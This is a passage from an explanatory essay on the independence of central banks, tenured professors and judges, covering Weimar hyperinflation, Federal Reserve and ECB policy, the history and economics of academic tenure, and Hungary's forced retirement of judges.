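| October | 7.1 billion | 296 times |
| November | 726 billion | 102 times |
| December | 1.26 trillion | 1.7 times |

By the end of October, more than 99 per cent of Reichsbank notes were less than thirty days old. Prices rose even faster than the number of notes, because people spent marks as soon as they received them. On 11 November a one-kilogram loaf cost 428 billion marks. The bank was also lending to private firms at interest rates far below inflation, which Sargent compares to handing them public money.

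In one week of August the Reichsbank issued nearly a third of all the notes then in circulation. The Social Democrats gave Havenstein three days to resign and threatened to recall the Reichstag to dismiss him, according to a cable of the time reproduced in Papers Past's *Paper Marks*. Gustav Stresemann, the new chancellor, also wanted him out, since few people would trust a new currency with Havenstein's name attached. Stresemann complained that the bank was behaving like a "state within a state". Havenstein replied that the government could no longer remove him and that he would leave in 1924.

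### Stabilisation without Havenstein

Ministers could neither dismiss Havenstein nor give him orders, so they took responsibility for issuing money away from his bank. Rudolf Hilferding, the finance minister, first proposed splitting the Reichsbank into a gold-mark bank and a paper-mark bank. Karl Helfferich, a right-wing politician, wanted a new, privately financed bank whose notes would be tied to the value of rye. Paqué (2024), in *Auf dem Weg zur Stabilität*, explains that the cabinet soon preferred a new institution because the Reichsbank had a terrible reputation and Germany had too little gold.

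Stresemann ended the payments for resistance in the Ruhr in late September. On 15 October a decree created the Rentenbank, whose Rentenmark notes were secured on farm and industrial property. The decree limited the issue to 3.2 billion Rentenmarks and loans to the government to 1.2 billion. On 12 November Hans Luther, the new finance minister, offered the banker Hjalmar Schacht the post of currency commissioner. In *Hjalmar Schacht on the Stabilization of the Mark*, Schacht (1927) recalled that ministries needed his signature for any new measure affecting the currency, and that the cabinet would settle disagreements.

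The Rentenmark, worth a trillion old marks, appeared on 15 November, and the Reichsbank stopped lending to the government the same day. Havenstein died of a heart attack on 20 November. In December the government chose Schacht to succeed him, against the wishes of the Reichsbank's directors. That month the government also sought to borrow more from the Rentenbank than its limit allowed, and the bank refused. Ministers cut the number of government employees by a quarter, and the budget went from a deficit of 335 million gold marks in December to a surplus of 124 million in January. Sargent credits the limit on lending and the balanced budget with ending the inflation, and calls the change of currency unit cosmetic.

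Historians disagree about how much of the hyperinflation to blame on the Reichsbank. Mee concludes that the Autonomy Law inadvertently prolonged the crisis by keeping Havenstein in office. Paqué holds the bank ultimately responsible for the expansion of the money supply but attributes the budget deficit mainly to the cost of the Ruhr crisis. Angeloni (2023), in *Enduring lessons from the German hyperinflation 1923-2023*, blames two mistaken ideas that politicians and central bankers shared. They believed that the falling mark caused the inflation, and they accepted the "real bills" doctrine, which held that new money could not be inflationary if it financed production. Holtfrerich judges the early years less harshly because inflation kept Germans in work during the world slump of 1920–21.

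A power to dismiss Havenstein would have made little difference before August 1923, because governments wanted the money he was printing. Stresemann wanted to stop the printing, but his cabinet went on paying for passive resistance in the Ruhr until late September, and any new Reichsbank president would have had to finance the same spending. Replacing Havenstein earlier might have brought stabilisation forward by a few weeks. That would have mattered when prices rose nearly three-hundredfold in October alone, but a legal limit on lending to the state, which the Reparation Commission had asked for, would have helped far more.

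The Bank Act of 1924 strictly limited the Reichsbank's credit to the government and let a council of seven Germans and seven foreigners dismiss its president. The president, Schacht, still used his independence to make policy outside the bank. In December 1929 he publicly attacked the government's budget and obstructed a foreign loan until ministers agreed to set money aside to repay debt. Hilferding, the finance minister, resigned. The act also required the bank to hold gold or foreign currency worth 40 per cent of its notes. In the summer of 1931 foreign withdrawals brought the reserves close to that minimum, and the bank restricted credit during a banking crisis.

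### The Federal Reserve in the Depression

The Federal Reserve let the American money supply shrink by more than a third between 1929 and 1933. More than 9,000 banks failed. Depositors withdrew cash, and the surviving banks held back more of their reserves, so each dollar of reserves supported fewer loans and deposits. In *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the Federal Reserve could have offset this by buying government bonds, and that its failure to do so turned a severe recession into a depression.

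Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz put much of the blame for the Federal Reserve's failure in the Great Depression on the way the system was organised. Benjamin Strong, who ran the New York Reserve Bank and dominated the system, died in 1928. His successors in New York pressed for large bond purchases in 1930, but the other regional banks were reluctant and nobody could overrule them.

Peter Temin objected in *Did Monetary Forces Cause the Great Depression?* (1976) that interest rates on safe loans fell after 1929, which suggests that people wanted to borrow less rather than that money was scarce. Barry Eichengreen's *Golden Fetters* (1992) blames the gold standard, under which a country that expanded its money supply alone risked losing its gold. In 2006, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Christina Romer tested whether this risk had constrained the Federal Reserve by studying its large bond purchases in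 1932. They found no sign that investors expected the purchases to force the dollar off gold, so the Federal Reserve probably had more room than it used.

Evidence from Mississippi, which was split between two Federal Reserve districts, also supports Friedman and Schwartz. The Atlanta Reserve Bank lent freely to troubled banks in the southern half of the state, while the St. Louis Reserve Bank held back in the northern half. Gary Richardson and William Troost (2009) found that banks in the southern half survived the panic of late 1930 at a higher rate. Temin's objection is still partly valid, since lending to banks could not have prevented the fall in spending that began the slump.

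Allan Meltzer's *A History of the Federal Reserve* (2003) emphasises bad doctrine over bad organisation. Officials took low interest rates as proof that money was plentiful, although falling prices made loans expensive to repay. Many also believed in the real bills doctrine, which had led Havenstein to think he could safely print money for business, and so they thought they should let credit shrink when business did.

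In this case elected politicians were closer to the right answer than the central bank. The Federal Reserve bought about a billion dollars of bonds in the spring and summer of 1932, when Congress was pressing it to act, and stopped soon after Congress adjourned. In May the House of Representatives voted 289 to 60 for a bill ordering the Fed to raise prices back to their 1920s level, but the Senate did not pass it. Giving that House the power to override the Fed would probably have helped, although President Herbert Hoover was committed to gold and might not have used such a power. The inflation-bias model does not cover this kind of failure, because it assumes that politicians are always tempted to inflate too much.

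In 1933, after Franklin Roosevelt took office, Congress responded to the Federal Reserve's worst failure by authorising him to issue up to $3 billion in notes if the Reserve Banks would not buy that amount of bonds. He never issued them, but he took the country off gold and prices began to rise. In 1935 Congress gave more power to the board in Washington and removed the treasury secretary from it, which left the system better insulated than it had been before the failure.

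### Arthur Burns and the 1970s

Despite his legal protection, Arthur Burns largely gave in to Richard Nixon's campaign for easy money before the 1972 election. When Burns resisted in 1971, the White House planted a false story that he was seeking a large pay rise while urging everyone else to show restraint. It also let reporters know that the president might enlarge the board.

In a 1979 lecture, *The Anguish of Central Banking*, Burns said that the Federal Reserve had the power to stop the inflation at any time, but had been caught up in the same political currents as the rest of the country, which would not have tolerated the resulting unemployment. Athanasios Orphanides offers a less political explanation in *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003). Using the figures that officials had at the time, he showed that they badly overestimated the economy's spare capacity, a mistake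 that a central banker with no fear of the president could also have made. Both explanations are probably partly right, since officials under pressure to keep rates low have little reason to question a forecast that supports low rates.

Nixon would have used an override to loosen policy further. Policy was corrected through an ordinary appointment, when Jimmy Carter made Paul Volcker chair in August 1979, after inflation had become more unpopular than the measures needed to reduce it. Inflation fell from 13.5 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent in 1983, and unemployment reached 10.8 per cent during that period. Volcker had set out to control the growth of money directly, but Kohn points out that he dropped this method in 1982, when it stopped working, and still aimed to lower inflation.

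### The European Central Bank's bond purchases

The European treaties forbid the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. They allow it to buy bonds from investors, and it has done so on a scale that was little discussed when the euro began. It first bought the bonds of Greece and other financially weak governments in 2010 to calm the market. In August 2011 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, and his designated successor, Mario Draghi, wrote privately to Italy's prime minister asking him to change pensions and employment law and cut the deficit faster, subjects that the treaties leave to elected governments. The ECB began buying Italian bonds days later.

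The larger programme was easier to justify as monetary policy. Inflation in the euro area was below 1 per cent in 2014, 2015 and 2016, short of the ECB's target, and short-term interest rates were already about zero. In March 2015 the ECB began buying bonds at €60 billion a month to push down long-term rates. By late 2019 it and the national central banks held more than €2 trillion of public bonds under the programme.

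A group of German citizens complained to their country's Constitutional Court that the ECB's bond-buying programme exceeded the limited powers Germany had given the EU. The German judges asked the EU Court of Justice for its view, and in December 2018 it upheld the programme. On 5 May 2020 the Constitutional Court rejected that ruling by seven votes to one. It called the EU court's reasoning incomprehensible and held that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the purchases against their side effects on savers, house prices and government debt. It did not find that the ECB had illegally financed governments, but it ordered the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to stop taking part after three months unless the ECB showed that the programme was proportionate.

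The ECB did not accept that a national court could give it orders. But its Governing Council discussed the side effects of its bond purchases at its June meeting and published an account of the discussion. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. The parliament declared itself satisfied in early July, so the Bundesbank continued to buy bonds. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt to enforce the judgment further. The European Commission then opened proceedings against Germany for defying EU law. It closed them in December 2021, after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence and promised to use all available means to prevent another such ruling. That promise is hard to reconcile with judicial independence, because the government cannot instruct the judges.

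Asking a central bank to explain the side effects of its policy is a mild and reasonable correction. The German court's method was dangerous, because every euro country has a highest court, and a common monetary policy could not survive if each court could withdraw its country's central bank from it. The case reached judges partly because people who thought the ECB had exceeded its mandate had no other recourse. No minister or parliament may overrule the ECB, and the German government did not want the purchases stopped, especially in the first months of the pandemic.

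### The Federal Reserve's purchases and the case for a narrower remit

The Federal Reserve's holdings of securities grew from about $800 billion in 2005 to $6.4 trillion in 2025, according to FinRegRag's *Central Bank Independence*. It began buying on this scale during the 2008 financial crisis, after cutting its interest rate almost to zero. It bought mortgage bonds as well as government debt.

In *Does the US Need an Independent Fed?*, published in Chicago Booth Review, the economist John Cochrane argues that large bond purchases take the central bank into work that belongs to elected politicians. Buying mortgage bonds favours one kind of borrower over others. Buying long-term government bonds with newly created reserves shortens the maturity of the government's debt, because the Federal Reserve pays interest on the reserves at a rate that changes with its policy. When rates rose in 2022,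 the Federal Reserve began paying out more than it earned, stopped sending profits to the Treasury and built up losses of more than $200 billion. Defenders can answer that the purchases also held down the government's borrowing costs and supported the economy, but the loss is hard to describe as anything other than a fiscal cost.

Cochrane also doubts that independence alone restrains anyone. In 2020, he writes, the Federal Reserve willingly turned $5 trillion of new debt into money. He would keep the Fed independent but take away some of its tools, and Congress would have to declare any exception and take responsibility for it. He gives the Second World War as an example of a justified exception, because winning it mattered more than stable prices. FinRegRag proposes legal limits on reserve creation or interest rates, with temporary exceptions that only Congress could extend.

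The Rentenbank's fixed limit on lending to the state is a good precedent for these proposals, but the Reichsbank's gold rule in 1931 shows their risk. The exceptions therefore matter more than the limits. Congress would almost certainly have granted an exception in 2020, because it had just voted for the spending.

Kohn agrees that central banks should have fewer aims but is more willing to let them keep their tools. He thinks they weakened their position when they spoke about Brexit and climate policy, and when the Federal Reserve partly justified its strategy by the job prospects of disadvantaged groups. He treats financial stability as part of the job, since Congress created the Federal Reserve largely to deal with banking panics. He wants central banks to announce their criteria for bond purchases in advance, so that nobody mistakes the purchases for a way to fund the government. Politicians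 caused some of the expansion he criticises, as when Britain's chancellor added support for the transition to net zero emissions to the Bank of England's remit in 2021.

### The inflation after 2021

Inflation peaked in 2022 at 9.1 per cent in the United States, 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain, although each central bank had a 2 per cent target. The Federal Reserve was still buying bonds in early March 2022, and the ECB did not raise interest rates until July.

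Kohn blames the American error partly on the strategy the Federal Reserve adopted in 2020, which put more weight on a strong labour market and less on acting before inflation appeared. He and Gauti Eggertsson concluded that the strategy, and the accompanying promises about future policy, delayed the response. He acknowledges that many of the policymakers involved disagree. They blame poor forecasts and point out that central banks which had not changed their strategy made much the same mistake. Britain's experience supports their view, because the Bank of England raised rates three months before the Federal Reserve and still had higher inflation. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard found in 2023 that energy prices, food prices and shortages caused most of the early rise in American inflation, which no interest rate could have prevented.

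In 2025 the Federal Reserve reversed most of its 2020 changes to its policy framework. The Bank of England asked former Fed chair Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting, and in 2024 he reported that it relied on outdated software and should publish alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. A House of Lords committee had recommended in 2023 that the government narrow the Bank's remit. These corrections to methods and aims did not require anyone to dismiss an official or overturn a decision.

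A ministerial override would have been little use in 2021, when governments were borrowing heavily and did not want higher interest rates. Liz Truss campaigned in the summer of 2022 on a promise to review the Bank of England's mandate, because she thought it had let inflation rise. Within weeks of her becoming prime minister, her government announced large unfunded tax cuts, and the price of government bonds fell so fast that pension funds were in danger. The Bank had been about to start selling bonds but had to buy them instead. It said from the start that it would stop buying on 14 October, did so despite pleas for more time, and had sold all the bonds from this emergency programme by the following January.

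## Why do professors have tenure, and how can they lose it?

Outsiders find a professor's research much harder to judge than a central bank's record on inflation. Academic tenure therefore depends on other professors, who advise the university on whether a colleague has earned it and hear the charges if the university tries to take it away.

### Edward Ross and Stanford

In 1900 most American professors had no tenure. Edward Ross, an economist at Stanford University, worked on one-year contracts. Leland and Jane Stanford had founded the university with a railway fortune, and Jane controlled it after Leland's death. Ross began to anger her in 1896 by criticising the railway industry, according to Stanford News (2023). In 1900 he attacked Asian immigration in racist terms. She insisted that Stanford's president, David Starr Jordan, get rid of him. Jordan's letters show he knew this would violate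 academic freedom, according to Academe Blog's *The Ross Case* (2014), but he gave way and accepted Ross's forced resignation.

Ross took his story to the newspapers. Jordan pushed out one colleague who questioned the decision, and four others then resigned in protest, according to Stanford Magazine. One of the four was the philosopher Arthur Lovejoy. The American Economic Association sent a committee under Edwin Seligman of Columbia University to investigate, but it had no power to give Ross his job back.

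People still disagree about why Ross had to leave. According to another Stanford Magazine article, Jane Stanford may have objected to his opinions, or to his breaking the university's rules against partisan campaigning. Because he had only a one-year contract, nobody at Stanford had to prove either charge.

### The bargain of 1915 and 1940

Lovejoy helped found the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) in January 1915. Seligman chaired its committee on academic freedom, which investigated disputes at five universities in its first year, according to Academe Blog's *On the Anniversary of the 1915 Declaration of Principles* (2015). The committee also wrote the *1915 Declaration of Principles on Academic Freedom and Academic Tenure*. In it, the committee argued that trustees should have no more control over a professor's conclusions than the president has over a federal judge's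 rulings, and that in return nobody should hold trustees responsible for what professors say.

The committee's main reason was that the public needs experts it can trust. If people suspect that professors shape their conclusions to please a donor, even honest research loses its value. The committee therefore asked for permanent posts after ten years' service, written charges before any dismissal, and a trial by a committee of professors. It also warned the profession that if it failed to "purge its ranks of the incompetent and the unworthy", others would.

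The AAUP could not impose these terms, so it negotiated with the Association of American Colleges, which spoke for the institutions. Under their *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, a university may keep a professor on probation for no more than seven years. After that it must grant tenure or let the professor go, with at least a year's notice. It can end a tenured professor's appointment only for "adequate cause", retirement for age or a genuine financial emergency. The AAUP's later model regulations also allow this when a university closes a whole programme for educational reasons.

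The 1940 Statement gave economic security as a second purpose of tenure, because universities had to attract able people who could earn more elsewhere. Bunk's *The Real History of Tenure* argues that the familiar story, which begins with Ross, leaves out this economic side of tenure, which has its own long history as a protection for workers.

Professors, unlike judges and central bankers, serve a long probation before they get tenure. The Senate has to guess how a judicial nominee will behave on the bench, whereas a university can watch a professor teach and publish for six years before it grants tenure. But the professors with the newest ideas are often on probation, and they have to impress senior colleagues whose work those ideas may contradict.

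### Why secure professors hire better colleagues

Academic freedom is a weak explanation for tenure in subjects where nobody outside the university is likely to object to the research. *Incentives in Academics* (Carmichael, 1988) offers an explanation that covers those subjects too. A university's administrators want the best researchers but cannot identify them, so they rely on the professors already in the department. Without tenure, those professors would not recommend someone better than themselves, because they might lose their jobs to the new arrival.

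Suppose a professor without tenure must recommend either an outstanding job candidate or a good one who is slightly weaker than she is. She thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the university will later cut a post and dismiss whoever is weakest. Losing her job would cost her $300,000, so hiring the outstanding candidate has an expected cost to her of $60,000. She values working with a brilliant colleague at only $20,000, so she recommends the weaker candidate. If she had tenure, she wouldn't face that cost and would recommend the outstanding one.

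Carmichael argues that universities need tenure because professors choose their own colleagues, and without it they might hire weak candidates to protect their jobs. The owner of a football club does not need to give players tenure, because he can watch the matches and choose the next signing himself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenure and Faculty Self-Selection* (2010) calls tenure a necessary evil and presents this as the most persuasive argument for it. The theory may also explain why universities short of money sometimes close entire departments, since a professor gains nothing from having hired weak colleagues if everyone in the department loses their job.

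Other economic explanations have met objections. Richard Freeman suggested in 1977 that universities offer job security to compensate cautious people for doing research that may fail. In *The Efficiency of Tenure Contracts in Academic Employment* (2017), Cater, Lew and Pivato reply that other employers hire cautious people for uncertain work without promising to forgive very poor performance. They also ask why universities are moving away from tenure if it benefits them specially. Tenured and tenure-track posts fell from about 57 per cent of American academic jobs in 1975 to 34 per cent in 2015.

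Carmichael's argument can still hold despite that decline, because only the people who choose new colleagues need secure jobs. A university can employ many temporary teachers as long as tenured professors select the researchers. However, his argument justifies less protection than professors usually have. Fear of being ranked below a new colleague gives a professor a reason to hire badly, but fear of dismissal for missing classes does not, because the new colleague's talent has no effect on whether the professor turns up.

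### How a university dismisses a tenured professor

The 1940 Statement does not define adequate cause. Universities usually list incompetence, neglect of duty and serious misconduct as grounds for dismissal. Under the AAUP's recommended procedure, administrators first try to settle the matter privately, and an elected committee of professors may make informal inquiries. If that fails, the administration sets out its charges in writing. A faculty committee then holds a hearing, where the professor can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the administration's witnesses. The university has to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities.

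The committee reports to the university's president, who must give written reasons for rejecting its conclusion. The governing board then reviews the record. If the board disagrees with the committee, it returns the case with its objections, considers the committee's reply and makes the final decision. Professors therefore advise on the outcome but do not control it. Federal judges run their own disciplinary system, but they cannot remove a colleague either. The AAUP says that a dismissed professor should receive at least a year's salary unless the offence involved serious immorality.

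Few universities follow this procedure exactly, and many cases concern conduct that has little to do with research. The University of Arizona dismissed Matthew Abraham, a tenured English professor, after he took two full-time legal jobs in succession without prior approval. It also cited an email, copied to more than 30 people, in which he called his head of department "servile, spineless, pathetic, disgraceful". A university committee considered his appeal while he was on leave. Abraham said the university really dismissed him for years of suing it over public records and criticising its hiring. According to *Judge rules against ex-U of A professor who alleged wrongful firing*, a county judge found in 2026 that the university had just cause to dismiss him.

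As in Lisa Cook's case at the Federal Reserve, a charge against a professor may be true and still be a pretext. A list of permitted grounds for dismissal cannot settle whether it is one, so much depends on whether the university would have dismissed a less outspoken professor for the same conduct.

Nobody keeps an official national count of dismissals. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2005 that between 50 and 75 of about 280,000 tenured American professors lost their posts for cause each year, or roughly one in 4,500. This figure understates the procedure's effect, because some professors resign or accept a payment before a hearing, much as some federal judges resign before the Senate can convict them. Dismissals would also be rare if the six years of probation worked well, so the low rate alone is not evidence that universities tolerate incompetence.

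Budget cuts can remove far more people. In September 2023 West Virginia University's board voted to cut 28 degree programmes and 143 academic posts, although not all the people in those posts had tenure. Courts sometimes test whether a financial emergency is real. In 1973 Bloomfield College in New Jersey claimed a financial crisis, dismissed 13 professors and put the others on one-year contracts. The next year a judge ordered it to reinstate the 13. He noted that the college owned a valuable golf course and found that it had used its money problems as a way to abolish tenure.

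A university can also keep a professor in the job but take away much of its pay or status. Morse (2026) reported in *Pitt Can't Appeal Due Process Loss In Professor's Suit* that the University of Pittsburgh had violated a tenured professor's right to due process by suspending him without pay for a year and removing him from an endowed chair. In 2024 the highest court in Massachusetts considered pay cuts for tenured medical professors at Tufts University who had won too little grant money. It held that the promise of economic security in their contracts was binding, and sent the case back for a decision on whether Tufts had broken it.

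### Contract, custom and statute

American professors mostly owe their tenure to a contract or a university rulebook. Hundreds of colleges and universities have copied the 1940 Statement into their policies, often word for word, according to *Academic Tenure and Academic Freedom* (1990). The AAUP cannot enforce these policies, but it can investigate a university and publicly censure it, which may make recruitment harder. A professor can also sue for breach of contract.

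At public universities the US Constitution adds some protection, because a state may not deprive anyone of property without due process, and courts treat tenure as property. Custom can establish this property right without a formal tenure system. Robert Sindermann taught for four years at Odessa Junior College in Texas, which had no such system but whose handbook told teachers to feel that they had permanent tenure while their work was satisfactory. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that he could try to prove an unwritten understanding, and that the college would owe him a hearing if he succeeded.

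The First Amendment, which protects free speech, also covers public employees who have no tenure. Idris Robinson, a philosopher at Texas State University, was still on probation when he gave a talk about the Palestinian resistance in 2024. A year later, people who objected to the talk began calling for his dismissal in Instagram posts. The university put him on leave the next day and soon told him it would not renew his contract, although his reviews had been excellent. In May 2026 a federal judge ordered the university to reinstate him while his lawsuit continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders Reinstatement of Untenured Professor Allegedly Non-Renewed for Speech* (2026) explains.

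Robinson's case is weak evidence that free speech law makes tenure unnecessary, because the university offered no other reason for its decision and did not dispute that the talk was the cause. If it had blamed the budget, Robinson would have had to show that this was untrue, whereas a university has to justify dismissing a tenured professor. The First Amendment also does not bind private universities.

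Tenure did not protect Thomas Alter, a historian at the same university. Texas State dismissed him in September 2025, days after he spoke at an online socialist conference, and accused him of inciting violence. Like Cook, Alter won on procedure. A state court ordered the university to take him back temporarily because it had not given him a hearing. The university then held one, but the people who heard his defence answered to the president who had already dismissed him, and the university dismissed him again in October.

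British academics used to hold tenure under their universities' own statutes. The Education Reform Act 1988 appointed commissioners to rewrite those statutes so that universities could make staff redundant, including when budgets were cut. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted on or after 20 November 1987, so existing academics kept their old terms only until they were promoted. The House of Lords secured a clause requiring the commissioners to protect academics' freedom "to question and test received wisdom" without risking their jobs.

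Even the old terms were weaker than many academics had assumed. Hull University made Edgar Page, a philosophy lecturer, redundant in 1988 after 22 years, relying on a clause in his appointment letter that allowed dismissal with three months' notice. Page argued that the university's statutes permitted dismissal only for good cause. The university's visitor, an outside official who settled its internal disputes, rejected his claim, and in 1992 the Law Lords held that courts could not review the visitor's interpretation of the statutes.

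Wisconsin was unusual among American states in protecting university tenure by statute. In 2015 the legislature removed the protection through the state budget and allowed the university system to lay off tenured professors when it closed or changed a programme. The next year the system's governing board wrote tenure into its own policy, which it could later weaken. In 2024 the board approved laying off more than 30 tenured professors at the Milwaukee campus when it closed a college there.

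### Reviews after tenure

An AAUP survey found that 58 per cent of American institutions reviewed tenured professors in 2022, up from 46 per cent in 2000. Universities have often used these reviews to advise professors or set their pay, but several states have recently made them a way to dismiss professors.

| State | Laws | When the review takes place | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2022 and 2023 | Every five years | An improvement plan of up to a year, or notice of dismissal for the lowest rating |
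| Texas | 2023 | At least every six years | Dismissal on listed grounds, including incompetence and failure to complete an improvement plan |
| Indiana | 2024 | At least every five years | Demotion, a pay cut or dismissal for failing to foster "intellectual diversity" |
| Ohio | 2025 | After poor annual ratings in two years out of three | Censure, extra training or dismissal |

The Texas Senate voted to abolish tenure for new professors. After the House objected, the compromise wrote tenure into state law for the first time. A university board in Texas can no longer abolish tenure by itself, but the legislature now defines the grounds for revoking it. One ground is "unprofessional conduct that adversely affects the institution", which an administrator could apply to almost any remark that causes an outcry.

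Under Indiana's law, a board must review what professors teach as well as how hard they work, including whether they have exposed students to a range of political views and avoided opinions unrelated to their subject. Supporters think this protects students from one-sided teaching. It also lets board members, most of whom the governor appoints, judge the political balance of a course, which is close to what Seligman's committee wanted to prevent. The state's 2025 budget law added productivity reviews for tenured professors and set minimum numbers of graduates for each degree. Public universities responded by agreeing to cut or merge more than 400 programmes.

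Florida's 2023 law made the university president the last level of appeal in personnel disputes, which shut out the independent arbitrators that faculty unions had relied on. Ohio barred unions from negotiating over reviews and tenure. These changes may matter more than how often reviews happen. Under Carmichael's theory, a review that checks whether a professor teaches her classes and does some research would not discourage her from hiring better people. But if administrators apply vague standards and nobody outside the university can overrule them, professors may fear a review for the same reasons Ross had to fear Jane Stanford.

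There is little good evidence about the effects so far. In Florida's first round, reviewers found that most professors met or exceeded expectations, and the University of Florida gave notice to only a handful. Some professors may have retired or moved to avoid a review, and they would not appear in the ratings. In a 2023 survey by AAUP branches in four southern states, about two-thirds of the professors who answered said they would not recommend their state to colleagues. Unhappy professors are more likely to answer such a survey, and many who talk of leaving end up staying.

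### Do tenured professors stop working?

The usual complaint against tenure is that it rewards people for working hard until they get it and then removes the reason to continue. Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, tested this on 980 professors from the top 50 American departments of economics and finance. They counted each professor's papers in 51 leading journals from five years before tenure to ten years after, giving each author of a joint paper an equal share of the credit. They also counted "homeruns", papers among the 10 per cent most cited of their year.

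Both counts peaked around the time of tenure and then fell.

| Economists who received tenure at | Papers, first two years after | Papers, next eight years | Homeruns, first two years after | Homeruns, next eight years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All universities | −30% | −15% | −30% | −35% |
| US public universities | −36% | −16% | −43% | −44% |
| US private universities | −30% | −12% | −25% | −32% |

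Ten years after tenure, the average economist was publishing about 40 per cent fewer papers than at the peak, and about 55 per cent fewer very highly cited ones. Papers in the least-cited tenth became more common.

Part of the early fall is regression to the mean, because universities grant tenure after a run of success that few people sustain. Brogaard and his colleagues accept this and put more weight on the later decline. They also tested whether age could explain the pattern by separating economists who received tenure after five, six and seven years. Output in each group peaked at about the time of tenure, so the peak moved with the tenure decision rather than with the number of years since the doctorate.

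Committee work is another possible cause, since tenured professors have more of it. Brogaard and colleagues argue that busy professors would drop their weaker projects first, so the share of homeruns should rise, but it fell from 20 to 15 per cent. Their reasoning depends on professors being able to predict which projects will succeed, and on a shortage of time not making every paper worse.

Brogaard and colleagues conclude that tenured economists take fewer risks, though the figures fit a decline in quality better. Riskier work should produce more failures and more great successes, and safer work fewer of both. Tenured economists produced more failures and fewer great successes. They may instead have taken on harder problems and mostly failed, which tenure is supposed to allow. Brogaard and colleagues found no sign that tenured economists moved into new journals and subjects, but their data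 covered only economics and finance journals, so an economist who turned to medical research or wrote a book would appear inactive.

In a larger study, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (PNAS, 2025), Giorgio Tripodi and colleagues followed more than 12,000 American researchers in 15 disciplines. Output generally rose steeply before tenure, then stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology and chemistry but fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. A likely reason is that laboratories need a constant flow of grants to pay their staff, and tenure does not supply them. Economics resembles mathematics in this respect, so Brogaard's economists were probably a poor guide to universities as a whole.

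Tripodi and his colleagues also found that researchers did more novel work after tenure, though fewer of their papers became highly cited. That supports the old argument that people with secure jobs take more risks, and suggests that most of those risks do not lead to highly cited work. Comparisons with researchers in places without tenure suggested that the tenure decision itself was the turning point.

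People disagree about whether the problem is the rise in output before tenure or the decline after it. Jessica Calarco, a sociologist, thinks the results show why so many researchers feel "completely burnt out by the time they get to tenure", according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Do academics publish less after getting tenured?*. She thinks the pressure before tenure pushes output too high and favours quantity over longer projects. But the prospect of tenure is partly why young researchers work so hard, so abolishing it might reduce the peak as well as the decline. Brogaard and colleagues warned against treating their article as an indictment of tenure, because they had measured only one of its effects.

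Tenure also lasts longer than its designers intended. The 1940 Statement assumed that professors would retire at a fixed age. Congress banned compulsory retirement for most workers in 1986 but let universities require professors to retire at 70 until 1994. Ashenfelter and Card (2002), in *Did the Elimination of Mandatory Retirement Affect Faculty Retirement?*, surveyed a large sample of institutions before and after the exemption ended. The share of 70- and 71-year-olds who retired each year fell by two-thirds, to about the rate for 69-year-olds. The change had no measurable effect on professors under 70.

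The comparison is persuasive because the law changed on a known date and affected only people who had reached the old retirement age. It shows that many professors had been leaving because they had to, but it does not measure how well those who stayed did their jobs. Universities can no longer make professors retire at a fixed age, and proving incompetence is slow and humiliating, so many universities offer older professors money to retire.

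## What happens when a government breaks the protection?

The US Senate stopped Franklin Roosevelt from adding justices in 1937, and the Supreme Court has so far kept Lisa Cook in office. Governments in Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Mexico met weaker resistance when they removed judges or central bankers. Each said it was making officials answer to the public or correcting an unfair system. Voters in Hungary and Poland have since replaced those governments, and the new ones have had to decide what to do with the officials their predecessors left in office.

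### Hungary's early retirements

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in parliament, enough to write a new constitution on their own. From 1 January 2012 judges had to retire at 62, the general pension age, instead of 70. The change forced out about 274 judges, a tenth of the bench, and affected senior posts most. Halmai (2018), in *The Early Retirement Age of the Hungarian Judges*, counts four of the five presidents of appeal courts and 20 of the 74 Supreme Court judges among them. Parliament had frozen judicial appointments in mid-2011, so the head of a new National Judicial Office, elected by parliament, could help choose the replacements.

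András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, was too young to retire. The law required him to comment on bills that affected the courts, and he criticised several. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016), a Fidesz politician said in April 2011 that only the Supreme Court's name would change and its president would stay. But in November, within three weeks of Baka telling parliament that the new office's powers were unconstitutional, members of parliament proposed ending his term. He lost the presidency on 1 January 2012, three and a half years early, when the Supreme Court became the Kúria. Candidates to lead the Kúria needed five years' service as a judge, and Donmez (2026) explains in *Andras Baka* that his 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count.

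Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled the retirement rule on 16 July 2012, about two weeks after most of the judges had left. It held that parliament could lower the retirement age only gradually. But the ruling did not put anyone back in office, and Hungary's head of state said he had no power to withdraw his decisions releasing the judges.

The Hungarian government's *The retirement of judges* presents the eight-year cut in judges' retirement age as part of a general pension reform. The government told the EU Court of Justice that it wanted one retirement age for the whole public sector and more openings for young lawyers. The Court's *The radical lowering of the retirement age for Hungarian judges* (2012) explains why neither aim justified the law. Hungary cut the judges' retirement age all at once, while planning to raise everybody else's by three years over eight years. And because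 eight age groups of judges would leave in 2012 but only one in 2013, young lawyers would get many vacancies at first and very few afterwards. In November 2012 the Court found unlawful age discrimination and did not rule on judicial independence.

The law removed these judges by date of birth, whatever they had done. Examining their records might have been easier to justify, since many had begun their careers under communist rule.

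A 2013 law let the judges return, take a stand-by post or accept a year's salary. Court presidents and heads of division could regain those positions only if nobody else had filled them. According to a case file on Lexploria, a legal database, only two such positions were still vacant nationwide. All 164 judges who sued won, but only 56 went back. The European Commission closed its case that November, satisfied that Hungary had complied. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated Baka's freedom of expression and his right to a court. It awarded him €70,000 but had no power to give him his job back.

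### Poland's ordinary laws

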